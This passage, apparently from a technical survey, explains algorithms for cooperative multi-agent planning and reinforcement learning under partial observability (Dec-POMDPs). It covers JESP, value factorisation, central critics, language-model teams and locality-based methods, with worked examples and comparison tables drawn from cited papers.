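Joint equilibrium-based search for policies (JESP), which Nair and colleagues introduced in 2003, starts from a random joint policy and replaces each agent's policy in turn with a best response to the others' policies. The team's value never falls, because an agent can always keep its current policy. The search stops when no agent can improve the team's value by changing only its own policy, so the result is a Nash equilibrium.

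This removes the largest of the costs that come with more agents. In a three-step tiger problem with five agents, one round of JESP considers at most 5 × 2,187 = 10,935 policies, while brute force considers 5 × 10¹⁶. (In the worst case JESP could need enough rounds to pass through every joint policy, but Nair and colleagues found that it needed far fewer evaluations than brute force.)

The time needed to compute a best response still grows exponentially with the number of agents, because the agent has to consider what all the others may have observed. Nair and colleagues timed two methods on the two-agent tiger problem. Trying every policy took 318 seconds for three steps. Dynamic programming took too little time to measure for three steps, 1.4 seconds for six and 30 seconds for seven. Its running time is proportional to (|A||O|^N)^h, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations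 per agent, N is the number of agents and h is the number of steps. Each extra step in the tiger problem should therefore multiply the time by about 12 for two agents, 24 for three and 96 for five.

The main weakness of JESP is that it can stop at a poor equilibrium. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* gives an example with one step and these team rewards:

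| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −10 | 6 |

Both agents should play B. But once both play A, either one would get the team −10 by switching alone, so JESP stops at 2. Where it ends up depends on where it starts. If agent 2 initially plays A with probability p, agent 1's best response is A when

$$2p - 10(1-p) > -10p + 6(1-p)$$

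that is, when p is above 4/7. If p is drawn at random between 0 and 1, JESP gets stuck in 43% of runs. Starting again from new random policies helps a lot here, and five runs would all get stuck only 1.4% of the time. A game with many steps can have far more poor equilibria, though.

The same thing happened in a variant of the tiger problem in which the agents lose nothing if they open the right-hand door together and find the tiger. Opening that door together yields 20 or 0 with equal probability, so doing it twice yields a total of 20 on average. JESP found this policy with restarts, but a single run sometimes settled on listening twice, for a total of −4, because an agent whose partner is listening expects −46 from opening a door alone.

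### When only the starting state is uncertain

JESP can handle much larger problems if its best responses are easier to compute. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) considers teams that are uncertain only about the starting state. After that, the state and the joint action determine the next state and what each agent observes. This model suits some high-level robot planning, such as finding a route when certain roads may be blocked.

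Planning is easier in such a world because observations can only rule out possible starting states, and nothing random happens later to make the agent less certain. If the other agents follow fixed deterministic policies, their behaviour is also determined by the starting state, so the best-response problem is deterministic too. The algorithm, IDPP, is the usual JESP loop with a solver built for deterministic POMDPs. Each agent plans its first policy as if its teammates could see the state.

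You and colleagues tested IDPP on two problems. In the first, two agents travel across a grid of roads, some of which may be blocked. Each agent earns 500 for reaching its own destination, minus the cost of travelling, and later rewards are discounted. The agents can't talk, but they see each other's positions, so if one turns back, the other can infer that a road is blocked. In the second, two agents find boxes and carry them to goal squares for 100 each. The table compares IDPP with MCJESP, an earlier version of JESP that computes best responses by sampling.

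| Problem | States | Observations per agent | IDPP: reward and time | MCJESP: reward and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 3 × 3 | 2,600 | 279 | 913 in 2 s | 874 in 159 s |
| Roads, 5 × 5 | over 10 million | 1,830 | 873 in 1,707 s | 531 in 4,116 s |
| Boxes, 4 × 3 | 4,700 | 166 | 184 in 2 s | 178 in 384 s |
| Boxes, 5 × 5 | 2.8 million | 1,750 | 316 in 4,662 s | 237 in 8,510 s |

A third version of JESP, which builds the full best-response model, did slightly better than IDPP on both small problems but couldn't handle the larger ones. The original multi-agent A∗ ran out of memory on the smallest road problem with a horizon of ten. On the largest road problem, IDPP's starting policies alone earned 517, so most of its advantage over MCJESP came from the agents adjusting to each other afterward.

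These are very large problems by the standards of Dec-POMDPs, but each has only two agents. On the 5 × 5 grid, a third agent would multiply the number of states by 25, to about 256 million. The best-response problem would grow even more, because its states also include where each of the other agents is in its policy. The method doesn't apply if actions can fail or sensors can be wrong.

### Giving each agent a small memory

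A finite-state controller replaces the policy tree with a fixed number K of memory states. Each memory state has an action, and each observation moves the agent to another memory state. There are

$$\left(|A|\,K^{|O|}\right)^{K}$$

such controllers for one agent, whatever the horizon. With three memory states in the tiger problem, this is 19,683. The number of joint policies is still exponential in the number of agents, at 387 million for two and 3 × 10²¹ for five. Searching for the best controllers is also difficult, so planners usually settle for good ones. Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2007), in *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, treat the search as a nonlinear optimisation problem and found good solutions with compact controllers.

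Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration (RS-CPI), from 2026, limits memory in a similar way. At each step, an agent follows a rule that uses its current observation and memory state to determine its action and next memory state. The rule can differ from step to step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and improves one agent's rule at a time. Like JESP, this approach could get stuck, so RS-CPI makes two changes.

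First, it begins by overvaluing good outcomes. In place of the expected reward of X, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda X}\right]$$

with λ above 0. In the payoff table above, suppose agent 2 plays A with probability 0.9. Agent 1's expected reward is 0.8 for A and −8.4 for B, so ordinary JESP chooses A and gets stuck. With λ = 1, the scores are about 1.9 for A and 3.7 for B, so agent 1 chooses B. Agent 2 then does the same, and the team gets 6. The algorithm gradually lowers λ to 0, where the formula becomes the ordinary expected reward, so this optimism affects where the search goes but not how it judges the final policy.

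Second, it mixes each new rule with the old one instead of replacing it. Otherwise, the policies lose all their randomness after one round, so some situations never occur and the planner can't estimate which actions would be good in them. In box pushing over 100 steps, the full algorithm scored 2,352, while versions without one or both of these changes scored less than 800.

For any fixed λ, the value never falls, and the search converges to a joint policy that no single change to one agent's rule at one step can improve. This guarantee is weaker than that of JESP, which can change all of an agent's rules together. Using memory well often takes two changes at once. For example, one rule must store a growl and a later rule must use it, and neither change helps alone.

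The paper describes the running time as polynomial in the numbers of states, observations, actions and memory states, which is true for a fixed number of agents. At each step, the algorithm needs a value for every combination of a state with all the agents' actions and next memory states, or |S|(|A|K)^N values. The tiger problem with two memory states requires 72 values for two agents, 15,552 for five and 121 million for ten. The experiments all used two agents.

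The table shows the values that RS-CPI reached over 100 steps with different amounts of memory. An agent with one memory state acts only on its latest observation and the step number.

| Problem | One memory state | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team tiger | −123.0 | 120.3 | 145.1 | 152.0 |
| Box pushing | 2,228.6 | 2,352.2 | 2,410.7 | 2,421.3 |
| Mars rovers | 252.6 | 252.0 | 253.9 | not tested |

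Agents need memory in the tiger problem, but almost none in the two larger problems. In box pushing, a team with no memory earns 92% as much reward as a team with four memory states.

The rules of box pushing explain why. Two robots face each other across a small grid with two small boxes and one large one. Pushing a small box to the goal area earns 10, and pushing the large box there earns 100 but requires both robots to push at once. Each robot sees only what is directly in front of it. In the best memoryless plan, both robots see an empty square and move forward. They then see each other and turn towards the large box, and when they see the box, they push it. Each robot can tell from its current observation how far it has got, so it has nothing to remember. A move fails with probability 0.1, and the plan covers some of those cases. If one robot fails to advance, it still sees an empty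 square when it expected to see its partner, so it turns and pushes a small box.

The results for the tiger problem are less informative about how much memory the agents need. Two memory states are enough to follow the best three-step plan, since the agent can store the first growl and combine it with the second. Repeating that plan 33 times and then listening once earns 33 × 5.19 − 2 = 169.3. RS-CPI found only 120.3 with two memory states and 152.0 with four, so its shortfall comes from the search getting stuck. The Mars rover results also suggest that the search gets stuck, because a team with two memory states could ignore one and do at least as well as a team with one.

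### Finding an upper bound as well

A planner can calculate the value of any joint policy it finds, but that value doesn't show how much better the best policy might be. *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗* therefore runs two searches, one for a good policy and one for an upper bound on the value of every policy.

The policy search, PF-MAA∗, chooses one action at a time like the exact RS-MAA∗, but each agent uses only its last few observations, usually two or three. In box pushing, an agent that uses its last three observations has at most 5³ = 125 different histories at any step, however long the plan. The algorithm also merges histories when doing so causes no further loss.

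PF-MAA∗ also limits the number of partial policies it extends. A partial policy that covers only a few steps tends to have a high score because most of the score is an optimistic estimate. An exact search has to return to all of these policies. PF-MAA∗ discards those that cover too few steps for how far the search has progressed, so it is guaranteed to reach a complete policy within a fixed number of extensions per step of the horizon.

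Loose bounds do less harm in this kind of search because they only have to rank good policies above bad ones. PF-MAA∗ plans carefully for the next few steps. For the steps after that, it assumes the agents will see the state, or even get the maximum reward every time. In box pushing over 100 steps, three quick runs took 9 seconds in total, and three runs that searched more thoroughly took 401 seconds.

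The second search gets its upper bound by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. This makes the bound much easier to compute, because planning restarts each time from one of |S| states, instead of from beliefs whose number grows exponentially with the horizon. To tighten the bound, the search reveals the state one step late, so the agents must choose an action before they learn it.

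The table compares these upper bounds with the best values that any of the methods found. For the Mars rover problem, the policy comes from RS-CPI and the bound from RS-MAA∗. The grid policy comes from a genetic algorithm that searches finite-state controllers.

| Problem | Horizon | Best value found | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 253.9 | 265.7 | 4.4% |
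| 2 × 2 grid | 50 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 14% |
| Team tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17% |

The bound shows that the box-pushing policy is close to optimal. When Seuken and Zilberstein introduced the problem, their improved algorithm earned 2,112 over 100 steps, at least 13% less than the best policy now known, although they called those results preliminary. RS-CPI with four memory states is within 1.3% of the bound. Its agents distinguish at most 20 situations at each step, compared with up to 125 for PF-MAA∗.

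A large gap can mean that the policy is poor or that the bound is loose. In the tiger problem, the loose bound is probably the main cause. It allows an average reward of 2.06 per step, but the optimal plans that exact solvers have found for every horizon up to twelve average at most 1.73. The policy search also missed a better policy. Over 50 steps, PF-MAA∗ found one worth 81.0, while repeating the three-step plan 14 times and then following the best eight-step plan earns 84.9.

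On the grid, the policy search is a more likely cause. The best plans for long horizons include moves that lower the team's reward in the short run, and PF-MAA∗ tends to miss them because it looks only a few steps ahead. Its quick runs reached 37.5 over 50 steps, compared with 40.5 for the genetic algorithm, and its more thorough runs ran out of memory.

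## Learning decentralised policies from simulation

Most of the planners described so far use the model's transition and observation probabilities, but multi-agent reinforcement learning needs only a simulator. The agents play many episodes in it, and a training algorithm adjusts their policies towards actions that led to more reward. The algorithm doesn't have to list policies, because each policy is a neural network that training changes a little at a time. The network usually processes an agent's observations and past actions one by one and updates a fixed-size summary of them, so it doesn't grow with the horizon as a policy tree does.

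A team can have one network per agent or a single network that every agent uses. A shared network learns from all the agents' experience. It usually takes the agent's number as an extra input, so that agents can still act differently.

During training, the simulator has the true state and everyone's observations. Many methods use this joint information to evaluate the agents' actions but keep it out of the policies, so each agent can act alone afterwards. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

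### Splitting the team's value between the agents

Let Q(ō, a) be the expected total reward from now on if the agents have histories ō, take joint action a and then act as well as they can. Learning Q directly wouldn't help agents that act separately, because each agent would need everyone's history and would have to compare |A|^N joint actions to find the best one.

Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, approximate Q by a sum with one term per agent:

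$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\bar o, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(\bar o_i, a_i)$$

Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Each usually takes the action with its highest Qᵢ, and sometimes a random one.
2. For each time step, the algorithm adds up the Qᵢ of the actions the agents took. It compares this total with the reward plus the sum of the agents' highest Qᵢ at the next step.
3. It adjusts all the networks together to reduce the difference.

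The algorithm does not need to calculate how much of the reward is due to each agent, because it checks only the total. It also finds the best joint action by maximising each term separately, so ten agents with three actions each require comparing 30 values at each step instead of 59,049.

This works only if the agents' best local actions together make up the best joint action:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q(\bar o, a) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(\bar o_1, a_1),\, \dots,\, \arg\max_{a_N} Q_N(\bar o_N, a_N)\Big)$$

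Amato credits Son and colleagues with formalising this in 2019 as the individual-global-max principle. A sum isn't the only form with this property. In *QMIX* (2018), Rashid and colleagues allowed any function that never falls when one agent's value rises:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f(Q_1, \dots, Q_N), \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

A mixing network learns f, and its weights can't be negative, which guarantees that f is monotone. Other networks set these weights from the true state, so the same local values can combine differently in different states. The mixing network is used only during training, so the agents don't need the state when they act (*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, 2024).

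### A repair that only one agent should make

Both forms satisfy the condition for Q_tot, but the true Q may not fit either. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two broken components, each with its own agent. The system works if at least one component works, so only the cheaper one needs repair. Suppose the repairs cost 50 and 30 and a system failure costs 240. The table gives the true rewards and the closest fit of each form if the agents try all four combinations of actions equally often.

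| Who repairs | True reward | Closest sum | Closest monotone form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −240 | −180 | −240 |
| Agent 1 only | −50 | −110 | −53.3 |
| Agent 2 only | −30 | −90 | −53.3 |
| Both | −80 | −20 | −53.3 |

If agent 1 repairs, the team gains 190 when agent 2 does nothing and loses 50 when agent 2 also repairs. The sum can represent only one difference in value between agent 1's two actions, whatever agent 2 does, and the best compromise is the average, a gain of 70. The same happens for agent 2, so both repair and the team loses 80 instead of 30.

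The monotone form is more flexible, but it must rank agent 1's actions the same way whatever agent 2 does, and here the ranking reverses. Its closest fit gives the same value to all three joint actions in which at least one agent repairs. Each agent's own values still favour repairing, so both agents repair, as before. If the system needed both components, both forms would correctly lead both agents to repair.

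The agents may not keep making both repairs, though. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the fitting error with each joint action weighted by how often the current policy takes it, so the weights change during training. Once agent 2 repairs more than 79% of the time, agent 1's best action under the best-fitting sum is to do nothing. The team may then settle on one repair, possibly the wrong one. If agent 1 almost always repairs and agent 2 almost never does, neither has a reason to switch, and the team pays 50. Alternating best responses can get stuck in the same way.

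*Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) describes two later methods that loosen the restriction. WQMIX gives promising joint actions more weight in the fit, and QTRAN turns the individual-global-max condition into constraints that training encourages the networks to meet.

### Judging actions with a central critic

Policy-gradient methods don't have to split the team's value at all. Each agent's network gives a probability for every action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A second network, the critic, estimates what to expect. If θᵢ stands for the weights of agent i's policy network, each sampled action moves them in the direction

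$$A \,\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid \bar o_i)$$

where A, the advantage, is the difference between what the team earned and what the critic expected. A central critic can see the true state or all the histories. Like the mixing network, it is unnecessary once training ends.

An early example is MADDPG, from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017). Its critics also receive every agent's action. COMA, from 2018, uses such a critic to estimate how the result would have changed if one agent had acted differently. MAPPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2022, has become a common baseline. It limits how far each update can change a policy, and its critic receives joint information but not the agents' current actions. In IPPO, its independent counterpart, each agent's critic receives only that agent's observations.

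A central critic that sees the actions could learn the repair table exactly, but the agents might still not find the best entry. Bhustali and colleagues tested this with the Climb Game, in which two agents each pick one of three actions and observe nothing:

| | Agent 1: first | Agent 1: second | Agent 1: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2: second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
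| Agent 2: third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While agent 2 still acts at random, agent 1's third action has the highest average reward. Agent 2's best reply is its second action, which gives a reward of 6. Agent 1 then switches to its own second action, which raises the reward to 7. From there, any change by one agent alone lowers the reward.

The agents played 25 rounds, so the best possible total was 275, or 11 per round. Learners that chose both actions jointly always reached it. MAPPO didn't, and another central-critic method usually stopped at 175, or 7 per round. VDN got at most 150. QMIX reached 275 in only a few of its 30 runs.

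### Where the cost of more agents comes back

These methods avoid the exponential number of joint policies, but learning still gets harder as the team grows. One reason is that the shared reward depends on everyone's random choices, which makes it hard to tell whether one agent's action helped. This is the credit assignment problem. Building on *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2021), Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, approximate the variance of one agent's gradient estimate as

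$$\sigma^2_{\text{self}} + (N-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{others}}$$

In a simple congestion game, the measured variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. An algorithm can compensate by averaging over more episodes, roughly in proportion to the number of agents. This takes a lot of computation, but much less than exponential growth would require.

Some problems are worse than this formula suggests. The MADDPG paper gives an example where the chance that a sampled update goes in the right direction falls exponentially with N, even though the variance falls too. A similar problem arises when a team earns a reward only if every agent picks one particular action out of two. Ten agents choosing at random do this on average once in 1,024 tries, and all the other tries earn zero.

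Yang and Liu compared a new method with MAPPO and IPPO on a cloud computing problem where each agent assigns jobs to servers. The new method gives each agent an extra training signal based on a mathematical model of an efficient system, such as one with balanced server loads. With two agents, all three methods did about equally well. With ten, the new method scored −9.7, while MAPPO and IPPO scored about −29. The new method also scaled to 1,500 agents, where it slightly outscored a central rule that could see every server. However, it relies on an engineer already knowing roughly what the whole system should look like.

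Giving each agent its own reward also reduces the noise, though agents may then neglect the team. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) calls this trade-off a reward dilemma. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) trained MAPPO in a survival game with different numbers of agents. The average reward per agent fell as they added agents, but less so when each agent had its own reward. Noisy credit assignment is a plausible cause, but agents in larger teams also had to compete for food, water and stone.

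Each agent also has to learn while its teammates' policies keep changing, so an action that worked well earlier may work badly with their new policies. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that independent learners coordinated stably, repeatedly collapsed and recovered, or failed, depending on the size of the environment and how densely agents filled it. Updating one agent at a time holds the others' policies fixed during each update, but the algorithm then has to correct for the agents it has already updated. According to *COSAC* (2026), the variance of a standard correction grows exponentially with the number of those agents.

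The critic's task also grows with the number of agents, N. If the critic takes every agent's history as input, that input grows in proportion to N, which is often manageable. If it also has to evaluate joint actions, there are |A|^N of them for every combination of histories. A neural network doesn't store the values of these actions separately, but it still has to learn a function that distinguishes them.

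Some problems have enough structure to avoid most of this difficulty. Pezzetti, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that must reach a set of targets. They trained a policy for one agent travelling to any target, and a central program then assigned a target to each agent. This method scaled to 128 agents, while MAPPO failed with eight after two billion interactions with the simulator. However, the agents didn't affect one another's movements and the program could see all their positions, so the result isn't evidence about Dec-POMDPs in general.

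### How far learned policies are from optimal

In large problems nobody knows the optimal value, so researchers usually compare learning methods with one another or with simple rules. Bhustali and colleagues instead chose systems small enough that they could compute a near-optimal central plan for comparison. Their main system has four components, each with its own agent. A component can be undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and its agent can repair it, inspect it or do nothing. Inspections are sometimes wrong. The system works if at least k components work, and k ranges from 1 to 4.

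The baseline comes from SARSOP, a POMDP solver, which plans for a single controller that sees all the inspection results. The table shows how much more each learned policy cost than this baseline, for the best and median of ten runs.

| Method | How it chooses actions | All four needed, best run | One needed, best run | One needed, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | Central, jointly | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
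| JAC | Central, jointly | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| DCMAC | Shared information, separate choices | 0.3% | 6.8% | 7.0% |
| IACC | Local, trained with a central critic | 0.2% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| MAPPO | Local, trained with a central critic | 0.1% | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| IPPO | Local, trained with local critics | 0.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| QMIX | Local, trained with the monotone form | 0.0% | 12.5% | 19.6% |
| VDN | Local, trained with the sum form | −0.1% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
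| IAC | Local, trained with local critics | 1.2% | 14.9% | 30.8% |

Bhustali and colleagues report an average gap of 0.3% for decentralised methods when all four components are needed and 10.3% when one is enough. These averages use each method's best run and include DCMAC, whose agents share all their information even while acting. Without DCMAC, the second average rises to 10.9%, and typical runs do worse than the best runs used here. Every method's best run still beat the best simple inspection-and-repair rule, which cost 39% more than the baseline.

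When every component is essential, each agent should maintain its own, whatever the others do. When some components are spare, the agents have to agree on which ones to maintain. The best central plan maintained the two components that were cheapest to repair and let the others fail. The best IACC policy used the same division, and each of the two active agents repaired its component every five steps, offset by three steps, with no inspections.

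Part of the gap arises because a decentralised team has less information than the central controller, and part may arise because the team fails to learn the best policy available to it. DCMAC's results suggest that learning accounts for much of the gap, since its agents had all the information and their policies still cost 6.8% more. Comparing against an optimal decentralised policy would separate the two effects, but the study didn't compute one. The baseline is also uncertain when only one component is needed. SARSOP ran out of time with a plan costing 50.4 and a lower bound of 43.7, so the true gaps could be considerably larger.

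Systems with two and three components showed the same effect of redundancy. SARSOP could handle at most four components, so the study doesn't show how the gap changes in large teams. Earlier work had trained agents for systems with up to 100 components, but compared them only with simple rules.

### Teams of language models

Language models can act as the agents too, with or without further training. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, treat household chores as a Dec-POMDP in which sending a message takes time that an agent could spend working. Their planner, PCE, doesn't train the model. Instead, it prompts the model in three stages:

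1. The Planner proposes an action and explains why.
2. The Composer picks out the assumptions behind the explanation, such as "the cupcake is in the kitchen", and arranges them in a decision tree with an action at the end of each branch.
3. The Evaluator estimates how likely each branch is, how much its action would help and what it would cost. The agent takes the action with the highest likelihood times gain, minus cost.

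In larger teams, the model tends to group teammates to keep the tree small. For example, it might use one condition for whether any teammate has checked the kitchen, instead of a separate condition for each teammate.

Using PCE with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, two agents finished the chores in 42.8 steps on average, compared with 46.8 to 64.0 for four other language-model planners. Three agents took 34.6 steps and four took 28.5. Seo and colleagues conclude that PCE coordinates larger teams effectively.

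Finishing in fewer steps doesn't show that the agents coordinated well, because extra agents can speed up a search without coordinating, by looking in more places at once. The total effort also rose, from about 86 agent-steps for two agents to 114 for four. With perfect division of the work, three agents would have finished in about the time four took. Perfect division may be impossible, since two agents can't share one walk across the house, so the coordination could still have been good. Judging it would require the optimal number of steps for each team size, or at least results from a central planner or from agents that ignore each other. The tests with three and four agents had no such comparison, and the benchmark has only ten episodes.

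Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, did make such a comparison. They trained language models as a team with a shared reward and let them decide when to send and read messages. In one task, the agents search a maze for an exit, and the team succeeds if any of them finds it. If one agent working alone succeeds with probability p, then N independent agents succeed with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

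With p = 0.3, for example, four agents that never communicate would succeed 76% of the time, so the trained team had to beat the same number of agents trained to work alone. With six agents, it beat them by about seven percentage points. In the largest teams the advantage mostly disappeared, because independent agents almost always found the exit too.

Agents can't solve the other task without communicating. Each agent holds a private number, and at least one of them has to submit the complete sorted list. Agents trained in teams of four succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% for agents trained with individual rewards. Many of the latter learned to wait for the others' numbers and never send their own.

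The same agents still did much better than the alternatives in teams of eight and twelve, but struggled in teams of sixteen. In a team of N, each agent needs N − 1 numbers from its teammates, so if each number gets through with probability q, the agent receives them all with probability q^(N−1). When q is 0.95, this probability is 86% for a team of four and 46% for a team of sixteen.

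## Using locality and symmetry to plan for many agents

In the worst case, every agent's policy has to fit every other agent's, so the planner has to search through combinations of all of them. Many large teams have locality or symmetry that makes planning easier. Locality means that a sensor in a network, for example, may only have to coordinate with the sensors next to it. In a swarm of identical robots, which has symmetry, the planner may only have to decide how many robots do each job. A planner can use either property to avoid computation that grows exponentially with the number of agents, though the computation usually still grows exponentially with some other quantity.

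### Rovers with a few shared sites

Transition-independent Dec-MDPs have the simplest kind of locality, in which no agent's actions affect another agent's local state. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of rovers that explore neighbouring regions of Mars and can't communicate. Each rover knows its own position, the time left and the data it has collected. The rovers affect one another only through the team's reward, because two rovers can both collect data at sites on the boundary between their regions.

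Becker and colleagues write this reward as a sum of the rovers' own rewards and a list of adjustments. Adjustment k adds c_k to the total if every agent in a group G_k does its part. The value of a joint policy is then

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i(\pi_i) + \sum_{k} c_k \prod_{i \in G_k} P_{i,k}(\pi_i)$$

where V_i is the total that agent i expects to earn from its own rewards, and P_{i,k} is the probability that it does its part in adjustment k.

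For example, suppose a shared site earns each rover 8, but the second set of data is worth only half as much to the team. The adjustment is then −4. Even if rover 2 has thousands of policies, rover 1 needs to know only the probability x that rover 2 will collect data there to plan its best response. If going to the site would make rover 1 miss other data worth 6, rover 1 has only two policies worth considering, and it should go when 8 − 4x is above 6, or x is below 0.5.

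The coverage set algorithm finds all the policies worth considering for rover 1. The value of each policy is a straight line when plotted against x, so the best value is the upper edge of a set of lines, as in a POMDP. The algorithm finds the best policies for x = 0 and x = 1, then checks the point where their lines cross. If another policy is better there, the algorithm adds its line and checks the new crossings. Once no crossing gives a better policy, the algorithm computes rover 2's best response to each policy in the set and keeps the best pair, which is guaranteed to be optimal.

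With several shared sites, the lines become planes in a space with one dimension per site, and the number of crossing points grows exponentially with the number of sites. Becker and colleagues tested 200 random problems with two rovers and five sites each, and gave up on any problem that needed more than 600 policies. They solved every problem with two shared sites, 79% of those with three and 76% of those with four.

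The algorithm extends to more agents, and the number of dimensions for each agent depends only on the adjustments that involve it. The tests used only two rovers, but *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) later solved problems of this class with up to ten agents.

### A chain of sensors

The rovers always know their own local states. *Networked Distributed POMDPs* (Nair, Varakantham and colleagues, 2005) drops that assumption. Its example is a network of sensors tracking moving targets. Two neighbouring sensors earn a reward if they scan the same place at the same time and a target is there. A sensor can miss a target or report one that isn't there, so it may need its whole observation history to decide where to scan next. The sensors can't affect the targets or one another's observations.

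Let each link l be a group of agents that share one term of the reward. The value of a joint policy then splits in the same way as the reward:

$$V^{\pi}(s,\bar o) = \sum_{l} V^{\pi}_{l}(s_l, s_u, \bar o_l)$$

Here s_l and ō_l are the local states and histories of the agents in the link, and s_u is the part of the state that no agent can affect, such as the positions of the targets. The split works because agents outside a link can't affect its members' observations or rewards. When the planner averages over the outsiders' possible observations, the probabilities add up to 1 and the outsiders drop out of that link's term.

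Suppose four sensors form a chain. For every policy of sensor 3, the planner finds the best policy for sensor 4 and records the value. Then, for every policy of sensor 2, it finds the best policy for sensor 3, adding in the recorded values, and so on up the chain. With N sensors and p policies each, this takes (N − 1)p² comparisons instead of p^N. The sensors have three actions and two observations, like the agents in the tiger problem, so each has 2,187 policies for three steps. The planner compares 14 million pairs of policies instead of 2.3 × 10¹³ joint policies. For ten sensors, it compares 43 million pairs instead of 2.5 × 10³³ joint policies.

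The same method works for any network without loops. If the network has loops, the planner can break them by fixing the policies of a few agents, then solve for the other agents' policies, and repeat this for every combination of policies the fixed agents might have.

A more general method removes the agents one at a time. To remove an agent, the planner records the agent's best policy for every combination of its neighbours' policies. This links the neighbours to one another, because their policies now have to be considered together. The network's induced width, w, is the largest number of neighbours any agent has when it is removed, if the agents are removed in the best order. The planner then has to consider up to p^(w+1) combinations at once. The table gives this number for three steps with three actions and two observations.

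| Network | Agents | Induced width | Combinations considered at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10 | 1 | 4.8 million |
| Star, with one agent linked to all the others | 10 | 1 | 4.8 million |
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Every agent linked to every other | 10 | 9 | 2.5 × 10³³ |
| Square grid | 100 | 10 | 5.5 × 10³⁶ |

Exact planning can be hard even when each agent has few neighbours. No agent in the grid has more than four neighbours, but the grid is far harder to plan for exactly than the star, where one agent has nine.

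For local search, the number of neighbours does matter. Nair and colleagues adapted JESP, the method that improves one agent's policy at a time, so that each agent computes its best response to its neighbours alone and has to track only their histories. In each round, an agent changes its policy if it can gain more than any of its neighbours can, so agents that aren't neighbours can change at the same time. The method handles the grid easily because each agent has few neighbours, but the star is harder because the agent at its centre has to track every other agent's history.

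In tests with three to five sensors, the adapted method was about ten times as fast as ordinary JESP at the longer horizons, up to six steps. The exact method was slower by orders of magnitude and ran only on the chains of three and four sensors. Marecki, Gupta and colleagues (2008), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, noted that planners for such networks still handled at most five agents, though many applications involve hundreds.

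According to *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* (Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues, 2016), the value no longer splits into a sum when every agent observes the full state. A sensor at one end of the chain could then react to events at the other end, so its neighbour would have to plan for those reactions too.

### When influence spreads

In many problems the agents do affect one another's states, but only a little at each step. A factored Dec-POMDP describes the state as a list of variables and specifies which variables and actions influence each variable at the next step. The reward is again a sum of terms that each involve a few agents.

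One test problem has a row of houses with a firefighter between each pair of neighbouring houses. A firefighter can work only at the two nearest houses, and fires can spread from one house to the next. With five firefighters and six houses, each term of the value function at the last step involves two agents. One step earlier, each term involves four, because a fire next door may spread before the last step. Two steps earlier, each term involves all five, so the terms are no longer local.

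*Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2008) reports that using the structure that remains made planning about 100 times faster in a preliminary test. But the paper's exact method used that structure only at the last step and got no further than three agents.

When the reward splits into a separate term for each agent, the planner can keep a separate value function for each agent, as Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin show in *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*. These functions are made up of vectors with one entry per state, whereas the usual vectors also need entries for the other agents' histories, so the split can save an exponential amount of memory. The agents still can't choose their actions independently, because each one's actions can change the states in which the others earn their rewards.

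Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2013), in *Approximate Solutions for Factored Dec-POMDPs with Many Agents*, give up exactness and treat the value function as if it stayed local. Their method works as follows:

1. Decide in advance which small groups of agents the value function will cover. The groups in the reward are the usual choice.
2. Solve a small version of the problem, such as two firefighters with three houses, and use its values for every group.
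3. Starting at the first step, estimate how likely each group's histories are, treating most of the variables as independent.
4. Choose an action for each history of each agent with an approximate algorithm that passes messages between overlapping groups. Then move on to the next step without ever going back.

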